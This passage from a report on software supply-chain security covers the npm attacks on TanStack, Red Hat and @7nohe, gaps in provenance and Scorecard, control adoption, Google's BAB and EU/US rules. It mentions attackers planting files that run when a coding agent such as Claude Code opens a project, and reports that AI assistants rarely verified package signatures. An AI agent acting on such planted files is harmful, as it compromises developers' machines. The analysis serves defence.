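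Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) found valid provenance on all ten versions. The CyberSec Guru's article of the same title, a weaker source, reports that the provenance records pointed to the clean commit used for the last good release. This is plausible because GitHub starts comment-triggered workflows from the default branch, even if they then fetch code from elsewhere. If so, a user who checked the branch and commit would still have accepted the malware.

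### Four controls, three incidents

In this table, "passed" means that the control accepted the malicious package, and "bypassed" means that the attack went around it.

| Incident | Commit signing | Human review | Trusted publishing | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | No rule reported; bypassed if there was one | Bypassed: nobody merged the attacker's pull request | Passed, with a stolen short-lived token | Passed: right repository, workflow and branch |
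| Red Hat | No rule reported; bypassed if it covered only `main` | Bypassed: the temporary branches needed no approval | Passed: right repository and filename | Passed, but listed a temporary branch |
| `@7nohe` | No rule reported; bypassed if there was one | Absent from the comment-triggered release | Passed: right repository and workflow | Passed: right workflow and, reportedly, a clean commit |

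Requiring signatures on every branch might have helped Red Hat, unless the malware on the developer's computer could also use the signing key. It wouldn't have helped the other two projects, because the malicious code came from forks, where those projects' rules don't apply.

### Did provenance fail?

HeroDevs wrote that signing had worked "exactly as designed, and that's the problem". The opposing view is that provenance worked properly and the pipelines were at fault. The Eclipse Foundation's *Don't become the next Trivy* says that when a release workflow is badly secured, the attestation "just faithfully records a compromised build".

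The Eclipse Foundation's description fits the Red Hat case best. The provenance contained the evidence, but nobody checked it. BoostSecurity could still read the branch name in Sigstore's log after npm removed the packages.

It fits TanStack less well. Every field that SLSA lists was correct, but malware running inside the release workflow made the package, and a user would naturally conclude that the workflow itself had made it from the listed commit. And if the `@7nohe` records did list a clean commit, they pointed investigators to source code that didn't contain the malware. It is hard to call such a record accurate, even if GitHub did start from that commit.

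In all three cases, provenance correctly identified the repository and workflow, but it was much less reliable as evidence of what code the package contained. It still protects against an impostor who builds a package in another repository, which SLSA describes as a real benefit of Level 2. But it can't rule out that an attacker or a careless agent put unreviewed code into the official pipeline.

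SLSA suggests also requiring a source attestation. That should have blocked the Red Hat packages, whose commits came from unreviewed branches. It probably wouldn't have blocked TanStack's, because the listed commits were legitimate merges, or `@7nohe`'s, if the listed commit was clean.

### Who noticed, and how quickly

| Incident | First malicious release (UTC) | Public report (UTC) | How long the packages stayed up |
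|---|---|---|---|
| TanStack | 19:20 | About 19:50 | Hours, for most versions |
| Red Hat | About 10:55 | By about 15:00 | npm had removed them by about 21:55 |
| `@7nohe` | 20:00 | By 20:49 | About three hours, according to Wiz (2026) |

The TanStack postmortem's summary gives a detection time of 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the report about half an hour after the first release. Outside researchers reported the malicious releases, and the project had no alerts of its own. The maintainers couldn't unpublish most of the versions themselves because npm doesn't allow this for packages that others depend on.

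BoostSecurity saw the compromised account at Red Hat still pushing malicious code at 20:24, more than five hours after the first public reports. By then the attacker was also planting files that would run when a developer opened the project in VS Code or a coding agent such as Claude Code. Removing packages from npm did not remove those files.

Most of the warning signs researchers described were in the packages themselves. One `@7nohe` release was 5.7 megabytes, up from about 42 kilobytes in the previous version. A simple size comparison would have flagged it.

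TanStack's failed test runs were another sign of the attack, and SLSA says an alert for packages published during failed runs would have caught it within minutes. The postmortem calls the failed tests lucky, since malware that didn't break the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### What changed afterwards

TanStack removed the dangerous trigger, turned off its build caches and pinned the workflow components it uses to exact versions, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*. It also planned to scan its workflows automatically and require designated owners to review changes to them.

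GitHub made several changes of its own, but each left gaps:

- Since June, workflows that outsiders can trigger get only read access to the main branch's cache, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This closes the route the TanStack attacker used.
- GitHub's standard component for fetching code now refuses, by default, to fetch an outsider's pull request in the most commonly misused workflows. GitHub (2026) warned in June that this doesn't cover workflows triggered by comments, and the `@7nohe` attacker used one in August. Projects that fix the component's exact version, as SLSA advises, also have to upgrade it themselves.
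- npm began scanning packages for malware before release in July, according to GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026). OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* doubted that it would catch much, and a month later it failed to stop the `@7nohe` releases.
- Version 12 of npm's installer no longer runs packages' installation scripts by default, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) explains. This should protect users from malware like that in the `@7nohe` packages, but the AsyncAPI malware ran when a program loaded the package.
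- Dependabot now waits at least three days before it proposes a routine update, according to GitHub. That is longer than the malicious versions stayed up in the Red Hat and `@7nohe` attacks, but it doesn't protect someone who installs a new version directly.

The TanStack postmortem also criticized trusted publishing for involving no review of individual releases. npm's staged publishing, which became generally available 11 days after the attack, adds that review. BoostSecurity says this would have stopped the automated Red Hat releases. It would probably have stopped the other two attacks too, if the maintainers had turned it on and rejected unexpected releases.

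## How widely open-source projects use these controls

Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the packages on four registries and found that 2.0% to 6.6% had an attestation on their latest release, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages. These figures can both be right, because the first includes packages that nobody has updated in years, while the second covers only popular packages that release regularly.

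Researchers measure adoption in several ways, each with gaps. Some sample commits or packages and look for signatures. Others read a repository's settings, although hosting platforms hide some of these from outsiders. Automated tools can score many projects but recognise only certain signs of each practice. Registries can track activity on their own servers, and publish some of that data. Surveys and interviews can explain why people don't sign, as the interviews about Sigstore did, but the people who agree to take part may care more about security than most.

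### How Scorecard grades a project

OpenSSF, the foundation that hosts SLSA, also runs Scorecard, an automated tool that gives a project up to 10 points on each of about 18 checks. Every week OpenSSF uses it to scan the million open-source projects the foundation considers most critical, based on how many other projects depend on them. Researchers have used the scores to study whole registries since at least 2022, when *OpenSSF Scorecard* compared npm with PyPI.

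Three of the checks concern controls between a code change and its users. The Branch-Protection check awards points in steps, and a project has to complete one step before the next one counts:

| Points | What the main branch's rules must do |
|---|---|
| 3 | Stop people from deleting the branch or overwriting its history |
| 6 | Require one approval before merging |
| 8 | Require at least one automated check to pass |
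| 9 | Require two approvals, and review by code owners |
| 10 | Cancel approvals when new commits arrive, and bind administrators too |

The Code-Review check looks at roughly the last 30 commits. It counts a change as reviewed if someone approved it on GitHub or if the person who merged it isn't the one who committed it. Reviews by AI systems don't count. According to OpenSSF's documentation, a project loses 3 points if any bot's change went unreviewed, 7 if one person's change did, and 10 if more than one change by people did. A project that reviewed 28 of its last 30 changes can therefore score 0, the same as one that reviewed none.

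These deductions depend on whose account submits an agent's code. A project loses 3 points for an unreviewed patch from the agent's own bot account, but 7 if a developer commits the same unreviewed patch under their own name.

Scorecard's Signed-Releases check looks for files with endings such as `.asc` or `.sigstore` in a project's recent GitHub releases. A project gets 8 points if every release has a signature file and 10 if every release has a SLSA provenance file. Scorecard doesn't verify the signatures, so an empty file with the right name would presumably get 8. Scorecard has no check for signed commits.

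### A score for the file server

Scorecard weights each check by risk: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. The total is a weighted average:

```
total = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights
```

Suppose Scorecard ran only these five checks on the file server, which Dana publishes on PyPI:

| Check | Weight | Finding | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Protection | 7.5 | One approval required, but no automated check | 6 | 45 |
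| Code-Review | 7.5 | One unreviewed change by a person | 3 | 22.5 |
| Signed-Releases | 7.5 | No releases on GitHub | ? | Left out |
| Static analysis | 5 | No tool found | 0 | 0 |
| License | 2.5 | Full marks | 10 | 25 |

The total is 92.5 / 22.5, or 4.1. If Dana also put unsigned copies of her releases on GitHub, the question mark would become a 0 and the total would fall to 92.5 / 30, or 3.1. If she attached provenance files to those copies, the total would rise to 5.6. Neither change would affect people who install the file server from PyPI.

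OpenSSF warns that the total doesn't show which practices a project follows. The path-check patch wouldn't lower the total, because Lee's approval makes it count as a reviewed change.

### When an unknown looks like an answer

*Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025) reports Scorecard results for 146,951 npm projects. The Signed-Releases check was inconclusive for 97.7% of them, because most developers publish through a package registry rather than as GitHub releases. The check does not cover provenance on npm itself, so an inconclusive result does not mean that a project's releases are unsigned.

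GitHub shows some classic branch-protection settings only to administrators, including whether new commits cancel earlier approvals. When Scorecard runs without administrator access, it scores the project as if it met the requirements for those settings. A project could therefore get 10 out of 10 even if an agent can still swap `commonpath` for `startswith` after Lee approves the change. GitHub's newer rulesets make these settings public, so Scorecard can check them without administrator access in projects that use rulesets.

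Other projects use controls that Scorecard doesn't detect. Linux developers, for instance, review patches by email, but the Code-Review check detects only traces left by GitHub and two other review systems.

Scorecard can't check who uses two-factor authentication because GitHub and GitLab don't publish that information. PyPI has this data for its own users, and PyPI (2025) reported that more than 52% of active users had a phishing-resistant second factor.

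### Signed commits, branch protection and review

The best recent figure for signed commits, from 2025, is that about 10% of commits in 60 popular GitHub repositories were verified. This is weak evidence about less popular projects, and it includes commits that GitHub signed itself.

For branch protection and review, the largest sample is the one from Zahan and Williams:

| Check | Scored 0 | Scored 1–10 | Inconclusive |
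|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Protection | 85.9% | 14% | Under 0.01% |
| Code-Review | 74.6% | 24% | 1.4% |

A project can earn its first branch-protection points without requiring review, so at most 14% of projects had enforced review that Scorecard could detect. The share that voluntarily reviews some changes is probably much higher than the Code-Review row suggests, since two unreviewed changes are enough for a score of 0.

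Many of these projects are also dormant, so they have no changes to review. On a separate check for recent activity, 86.7% scored 0. The sample leaves out some of the largest projects too, because it includes only repositories that publish a single npm package.

### Trusted publishing and attestations

PyPI publishes statistics on trusted publishing. For npm, there are two small counts of the most-downloaded packages: *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), a developer's blog post, and *Half of npm's Top Packages Don't Use Trusted Publishing*, by Commit, a company that scores packages. Commit dates npm's trusted publishing to 2023, two years too early, so its count deserves some caution.

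| Control | Date | Counted among | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publishing, PyPI | End of 2025 | All projects, over 700,000 | About 7% (over 50,000) | PyPI |
| Trusted publishing, PyPI | 2025 | All files uploaded that year | Over 20% | PyPI |
| Trusted publishing, npm | About May 2026 | The 27 most-downloaded packages | 13 of 27 | Commit |
| Attestation on the latest release | About May 2026 | All packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | 2.0–6.6%, by registry | Solarin and colleagues |
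| Provenance, npm | April 2024 to September 2026 | Popular packages with at least four releases | 51.4% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Provenance, npm | April 2024 to September 2026 | Random packages with at least four releases | 25.9% | Santos-Grueiro |
| Provenance on the latest version, npm | April 2026 | The 50 most-downloaded packages | 6 of 50 | *I audited the top 50 npm packages* |

The total of 700,000 comes from an early 2026 post on PyPI's blog. Trusted publishing's share of PyPI uploads is about three times its share of projects, presumably because the projects that use it release more often.

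The four-release requirement explains much of the gap between 25.9% and the registry-wide figures. In one of Santos-Grueiro's samples, only 13.7% of randomly drawn packages met it. If none of the excluded packages had provenance, the share among all packages would be 0.259 × 0.137, or about 3.5%, which is within the range Solarin and colleagues found. This estimate is rough because the 13.7% covers five registries and some excluded packages may have provenance.

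The gap between 51.4% and 6 of 50 is harder to explain. The blog post looked only at the latest version of each package, while Santos-Grueiro counted a package if any of its sampled releases had provenance. Many of the most-downloaded npm packages are also small, finished utilities whose latest version may be older than npm's support for provenance. In addition, of 188 packages on npm and PyPI whose stable releases had carried provenance or an attestation, 19 later published a stable release without it.

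*PyPI now supports digital attestations* reports that 20 of 360 top packages had uploaded attestations when the registry announced support in November 2024. In three of Santos-Grueiro's 2026 samples, 40% of PyPI packages had an attestation on at least one release. Adoption has surely grown, but these figures can't show by how much, because the 2026 samples contain only packages that release regularly.

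Projects seem more likely to use a signing method if their registry requires it. Maven Central, the main Java registry, requires a PGP signature on every file, and 99% of the Maven packages Santos-Grueiro sampled had a signing key on record. Sigstore signatures are optional there, and 0.1% of releases had one. In *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) measured signing on Maven Central, PyPI, Docker Hub (for container images) and Hugging Face (for AI models). They also stressed the role of registries and their signing tools.

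They measured the quality of signatures as well as the quantity, because some signatures can't be verified. PyPI (2024), for example, reviewed the PGP signatures developers had uploaded over the years and found many that neither PyPI nor users could verify. It now rejects any attestation that fails verification at upload.

Research software has few of these records. Shan manually checked 30 high-performance and quantum computing projects. Two published signed releases, one had an attestation, and none published a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists a program's components. Even if these projects were a random sample, there are so few that the true share with signed releases could be anywhere from about 2% to 21%.

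### Does anyone check?

These figures describe what projects publish. Much less is known about who reads it. One sign of use is an optional setting added in November 2025 to pnpm, a program for installing npm packages. The setting blocks any release that has weaker evidence than an earlier one. For example, if a package has always had provenance and a new version lacks it, pnpm stops the installation when the setting is on.

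Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that turn this setting on. The search could not cover private repositories, and the share of repositories using the setting can't be calculated because nobody knows how many could have used it.

The check also blocks some legitimate updates. With the setting on, 16 of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages failed to install at their latest version. Version 6.3.1 of `semver` caused 14 of those failures. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand, without provenance, for people on an older version. Of the repositories that use the setting, 37.1% make exceptions to it, and 994 of them list this release.

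Santos-Grueiro then replayed 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The setting would have flagged 17 of them. It checks how strong the evidence is but not which repository the evidence names, so the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 through by adding evidence of their own. Refusing to install anything less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41. The setting would have flagged the other five if, as the study infers, they lacked provenance.

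### Nine trials in 1,920

AI coding assistants are increasingly the ones installing packages. Shan's experiment with six research projects is the most direct test of whether these assistants look at any of this evidence. Before the first trial, Shan registered a plan that fixed the main hypothesis and what counted as a check.

Each project had nine versions. A trial counted as positive if the assistant opened one of the added records before it decided whether to install:

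| Version of the project | Trials | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 384 | 0 |
| SBOM | 192 | 1 |
| Signed release | 192 | 0 |
| Signed release, wrong signer | 192 | 1 |
| Build attestation | 192 | 4 |
| Build attestation, wrong signer | 192 | 0 |
| Statement of the project's official channels | 192 | 2 |
| All four valid records | 192 | 0 |
| Contradictory project information | 192 | 1 |

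No assistant went on to verify a signature, so none could have noticed the wrong signer. The attestation row looks better than the others, but four trials are too few to show that assistants prefer attestations, especially since adding all four records produced no positive trials.

Claude Sonnet 5 produced all nine positive trials, in 360 attempts, while the other two models produced none in 1,560. Making the assistant ask for approval before each command didn't help, but a script granted every request, so the experiment didn't test how a suspicious human would respond. In a smaller test of three more powerful models, one of 194 trials was positive.

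The assistants had no internet connection, so they couldn't have consulted a public log such as Rekor. Each setup also used a single fixed prompt, and an assistant might well verify a signature if the user told it to. Still, the experiment shows that publishing the records has almost no effect on an assistant that has only been asked to install something.

### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

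Zahan and Williams found that, among the projects they studied, those with higher Scorecard totals had fewer known, unfixed vulnerabilities, including vulnerabilities in their dependencies. They then paired projects that scored above the median with similar ones below it, matching on developer activity, downloads, age, size and number of dependencies. The higher-scoring projects still had about 1.9 fewer vulnerabilities.

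In contrast, an earlier study of 2,422 packages found that higher scores were associated with more vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams attribute this to the small sample and incomplete vulnerability data, which is plausible, but their own results are also mixed. In the matched comparisons, branch protection was associated with fewer vulnerabilities and code review with more. Higher-scoring projects also took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, although the analysis without matching had suggested they were faster.

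Part of the main result may come from how Scorecard's total is calculated. One of Scorecard's checks takes points off for known vulnerabilities, and the paper describes the total as an average of all 18 checks. If the total included that check, projects with more vulnerabilities would have lower totals even if no other practice made any difference.

The number of known vulnerabilities is an imperfect measure of security. The file server's `startswith` flaw, for example, isn't counted until somebody reports it. A project with careful reviewers and many users may have more recorded flaws because more people are looking for them, which could explain the odd result for code review.

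Matching can't remove differences that nobody measured, such as developers' skill or available time. Solarin and colleagues separated the effect of a control from the effect of the projects that adopt it, but they studied a different outcome. They tried to rebuild packages from public information and checked whether the results matched the published files, ignoring minor differences such as timestamps. About 53% of npm packages with attestations matched, compared with about 27% of those without.

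The attestations themselves account for little of the gap. They name the source commit, but when Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the attested packages without that information, guessing the commit from version tags and dates as they had for the other packages, the match rate fell by only 1.5 percentage points. The researchers attribute most of the remaining 24.5-point gap to how the adopting projects build and release their software.

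## How companies and governments apply these controls

A company that runs its own software can refuse to start any program that lacks signatures and build records. Google does this on Borg, the system that runs its programs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines. An open-source project can publish signatures and build records, but it can't make users check them.

### Google's check before code runs

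Google calls the check Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). According to Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, it is meant to stop an employee acting alone, or a thief with an employee's login, from reaching user data. Google later put BAB's main ideas into SLSA. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) still presented Binary Authorization as Google's practice in November 2025.

Suppose Google ran the file server as an internal service. A change to the path check would go through these steps:

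1. At least one engineer other than the author approves the change. The owners of the file server have to approve changes that other people make to it.
2. An isolated build system makes the program and signs its provenance, which lists the sources, dependencies, build settings and hashes.
3. Someone asks Borg to run the program under the file server's service identity, the account it uses to request data from other services.
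4. Borg's central controller asks BAB whether the program meets the file server's policy. If it does, the controller issues a certificate for that identity and Borg starts the program.

By default, the policy requires that the provenance lead back to readable source code, that this code be in the approved part of Google's repository (which generally means someone has reviewed it), and that the startup settings have gone through the same review. Without the last requirement, an employee could expose far more than `/srv/data-old` by starting the reviewed program with `/` as its base directory.

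Borg, Google's cluster manager, won't start unreviewed code, even for someone who normally has permission to deploy. That person can't loosen the policy first, because policy changes also need review.

Services that don't handle sensitive data can have a weaker policy or switch BAB off. In rare cases, a service that does handle sensitive data can get an exception approved. A service with a good reason can also opt out of blocking, so that BAB only monitors it. At least once a day, BAB checks running programs against their current policies and notifies the owners of any that don't comply.

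In an emergency, a Google developer can override a block from Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) by setting a flag and giving a written reason. BAB logs the reason with a reference to a snapshot of the code. A GitHub administrator can also bypass review alone, but BAB automatically alerts the central security team and the team that owns the service when a developer overrides a block.

Google's description doesn't cover AI-written code, so it's unclear whether the developer who prompted an agent can be the only person to approve its patch. Google also exempts some experimental machine-learning code from human review before deployment and relies on other controls instead. This exemption could be large because Google develops AI models.

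Google tracks which services comply with BAB and publishes the results internally. Outsiders can read the policy, but the description doesn't include how many services have exceptions or how often developers use the emergency flag.

### Did Amazon require senior approval?

Amazon's rules are harder to establish. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported that the company's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March. One kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times, CNBC and others then described internal documents about the outages, and Amazon disputed much of the coverage:

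| Question | Press accounts | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute to the outages? | A draft document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in incidents since the third quarter of 2025; someone deleted this before the meeting | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
| Did Amazon add an approval rule for AI-assisted work? | Junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval | "That is false" |

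Rogelberg (2026) repeated the Financial Times's claim about senior approval. Amazon says the newspaper has corrected some of its initial claims but doesn't say which.

Amazon imposed a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 systems that directly affect customers, such as ordering and payments, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. NDTV, citing Business Insider, quotes Amazon executive Dave Treadwell as promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the retail site.

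Amazon's denial could be true even if the reset happened, because the reset covers every change to a critical system rather than singling out engineers who use AI. The reported senior-approval rule does conflict with the denial, and readers can't tell which is right without the internal documents.

Rules based on the system are also easier to enforce, since nobody has to know whether an agent wrote the patch. Amazon says that in the one AI-related incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. A rule that covered only AI-written code would have missed that change. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI" and blames its systems for letting one team's error spread too far.

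Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance. Its statement doesn't show whether engineers follow that guidance or whether it has reduced outages.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024) gives 11 December 2027 as the date the rest of the Act applies, and Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (September 2026) still gives December 2027.

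Suppose a company sells a storage device that contains the file server, and at 9:00 on a Monday it gets reliable evidence that attackers are using the `startswith` flaw to steal keys. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out the deadlines:

| Report | Deadline | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the company becomes aware | Tuesday, 9:00 |
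| Notification with an initial assessment | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Thursday, 9:00 |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available | Depends on the fix |

The company files these reports through a single online platform. They go to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to the national response teams of the countries where the product is available. The Act requires the company to notify these authorities, and ENISA says the platform protects confidentiality, although Brombach describes the first step as publishing a report.

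If a reviewer finds the flaw before anyone exploits it, the company doesn't have to report it. Severe security incidents have the same first two deadlines, with a final report due within a month of the 72-hour notification. An attack on a manufacturer's build like the one on TanStack would probably count as a severe incident if the malicious code could reach customers' devices.

From December 2027 the Act will also regulate the product itself. Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) reproduces the main provisions. Manufacturers must design, develop and produce products with security that suits the risks. Where applicable, they must also sell them without known exploitable vulnerabilities and, in most cases, with secure default settings. The Act separately requires an SBOM and regular security tests and reviews.

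The Act's requirements are intended to be "objective-oriented and technology-neutral". A manufacturer could use signed commits, provenance or two-person review to meet them, but the Act doesn't prescribe any of these or require a label on AI-written code. The duty not to sell a product with a known exploitable flaw would apply to the `startswith` line once someone discovered it was exploitable, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

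Dana would have few duties if she gave the file server away. The Act doesn't cover open-source software that its maker doesn't monetise, or people who contribute code to projects they aren't responsible for. She can accept donations as long as she isn't trying to make a profit. If she charges for technical support, the Act may treat her as a commercial supplier unless the fee only recovers her costs.

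Foundations and companies that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use may count as "stewards". They have lighter duties than manufacturers, but must report exploited flaws and severe incidents to the extent that they help develop the software. They can't put the CE mark, the EU's sign of conformity, on the software.

### US agencies now choose their own rules

In US procurement, an "attestation" was a form in which a software company declared that it followed certain secure development practices. Unlike the signed, machine-readable statements in earlier sections, the form didn't identify a file by its hash, and a user couldn't check it against a package.

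A 2022 memorandum, M-22-18, required federal agencies to collect secure software attestations from their suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that if a supplier couldn't provide one, the agency had to ask the White House budget office for more time to keep using the product. The government issued a common form for these attestations in March 2024.

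The Trump administration then dropped the requirement in two steps. In 2025 it withdrew a plan to write the form into federal procurement regulations, which many in industry took as a sign of disfavour, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 the budget office's director, Russell Vought, rescinded M-22-18 and a companion memorandum. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), he called the old process "unproven and burdensome" and argued that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security.

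Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. Lipner said the group's main concern had been that the form covered only some of the government's recommended practices. A company with a mature security programme would almost certainly follow those practices anyway. That doesn't show how hard the form was for a small supplier without such a programme.

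Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and set security policies that match their own risks. They may keep using the form, and may write contracts that let them request an SBOM. A supplier could therefore face the old requirement at one agency and no similar requirement at another.

### NIST's guidance

The form is based on practices from the Secure Software Development Framework, which the US standards agency NIST publishes. NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page lists version 1.1 as final. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, after an executive order called for an update.

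The draft *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025) divides each practice into tasks and gives examples of how to do them, such as signing commits and getting a code owner's approval. All the examples are explicitly optional.

One task in NIST's guidance is to collect, protect and share provenance data for every component of a release. NIST's definition of provenance includes the people and processes involved in making software, so it could cover an agent's part in a patch. But the task doesn't require recording that, and NIST suggests using a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists components rather than their authors.

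An organisation decides whether people should review the code, tools should analyse it, or both. A company that chose only a static analyser for the path check would be following the guidance even if no person read the `startswith` line.

NIST's separate supplement on developing AI models is written for the companies that build them, so it doesn't set labelling rules for the developers who use them.

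| | Is it binding? | Signatures | Provenance | Human review of each change | Label for AI-written code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, mostly from December 2027 | Not prescribed | SBOM required | Not prescribed | Not required |
| US budget office memorandum | Only on federal agencies | Not required | Agencies may request an SBOM | Not required | Not required |
| NIST draft 1.2 | No, unless a contract adopts it | Optional example | Recommended for all components | People, tools or both | Not among its code-protection or review tasks |

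Of the three, only the Act imposes anything like a general duty of care on software makers.

### Blocking a program and persuading a volunteer

A company can block risky changes because it pays both the author and the reviewer of a code change and owns the machines. It has a motive to block them because it loses sales when its website fails, but it also has a motive to let them through because it wants its engineers to produce more. NDTV reports that AI helped Amazon's engineers ship more code, which caused problems in the company's usual review process.

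Google says Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) was easier to introduce because most teams already reviewed code and shared one repository, build system and deployment system. Google first recruited service owners who wanted the check, then made it compulsory.

Open-source maintainers can refuse to merge a patch, but they can't make a contributor read it first or admit that an agent wrote it. The Linux kernel project dropped its AI label partly for this reason. Maintainers also don't control the computers where people install their software. The closest equivalent to Borg's controller is a package registry, which can reject an upload on behalf of every user, as Maven Central does when a file has no signature.

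The Cyber Resilience Act will make manufacturers responsible for their products, including the open-source code in them, so they have a reason to examine that code. A manufacturer could ask Dana for provenance or a second reviewer on her open-source project, but she could refuse. It could also pay for the extra work. Under the Act, a manufacturer's financial support doesn't by itself make her project commercial.

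Companies depend on that work because their own controls often start only when outside code arrives. When Google imports a new version of an open-source component, it checks that the change is appropriate, for example that the version is the latest one. But it often can't ensure that outside developers reviewed every change the way its own engineers would. If the file server's maintainers had merged the `startswith` patch, Google could import it in a routine update, and BAB would let it run.
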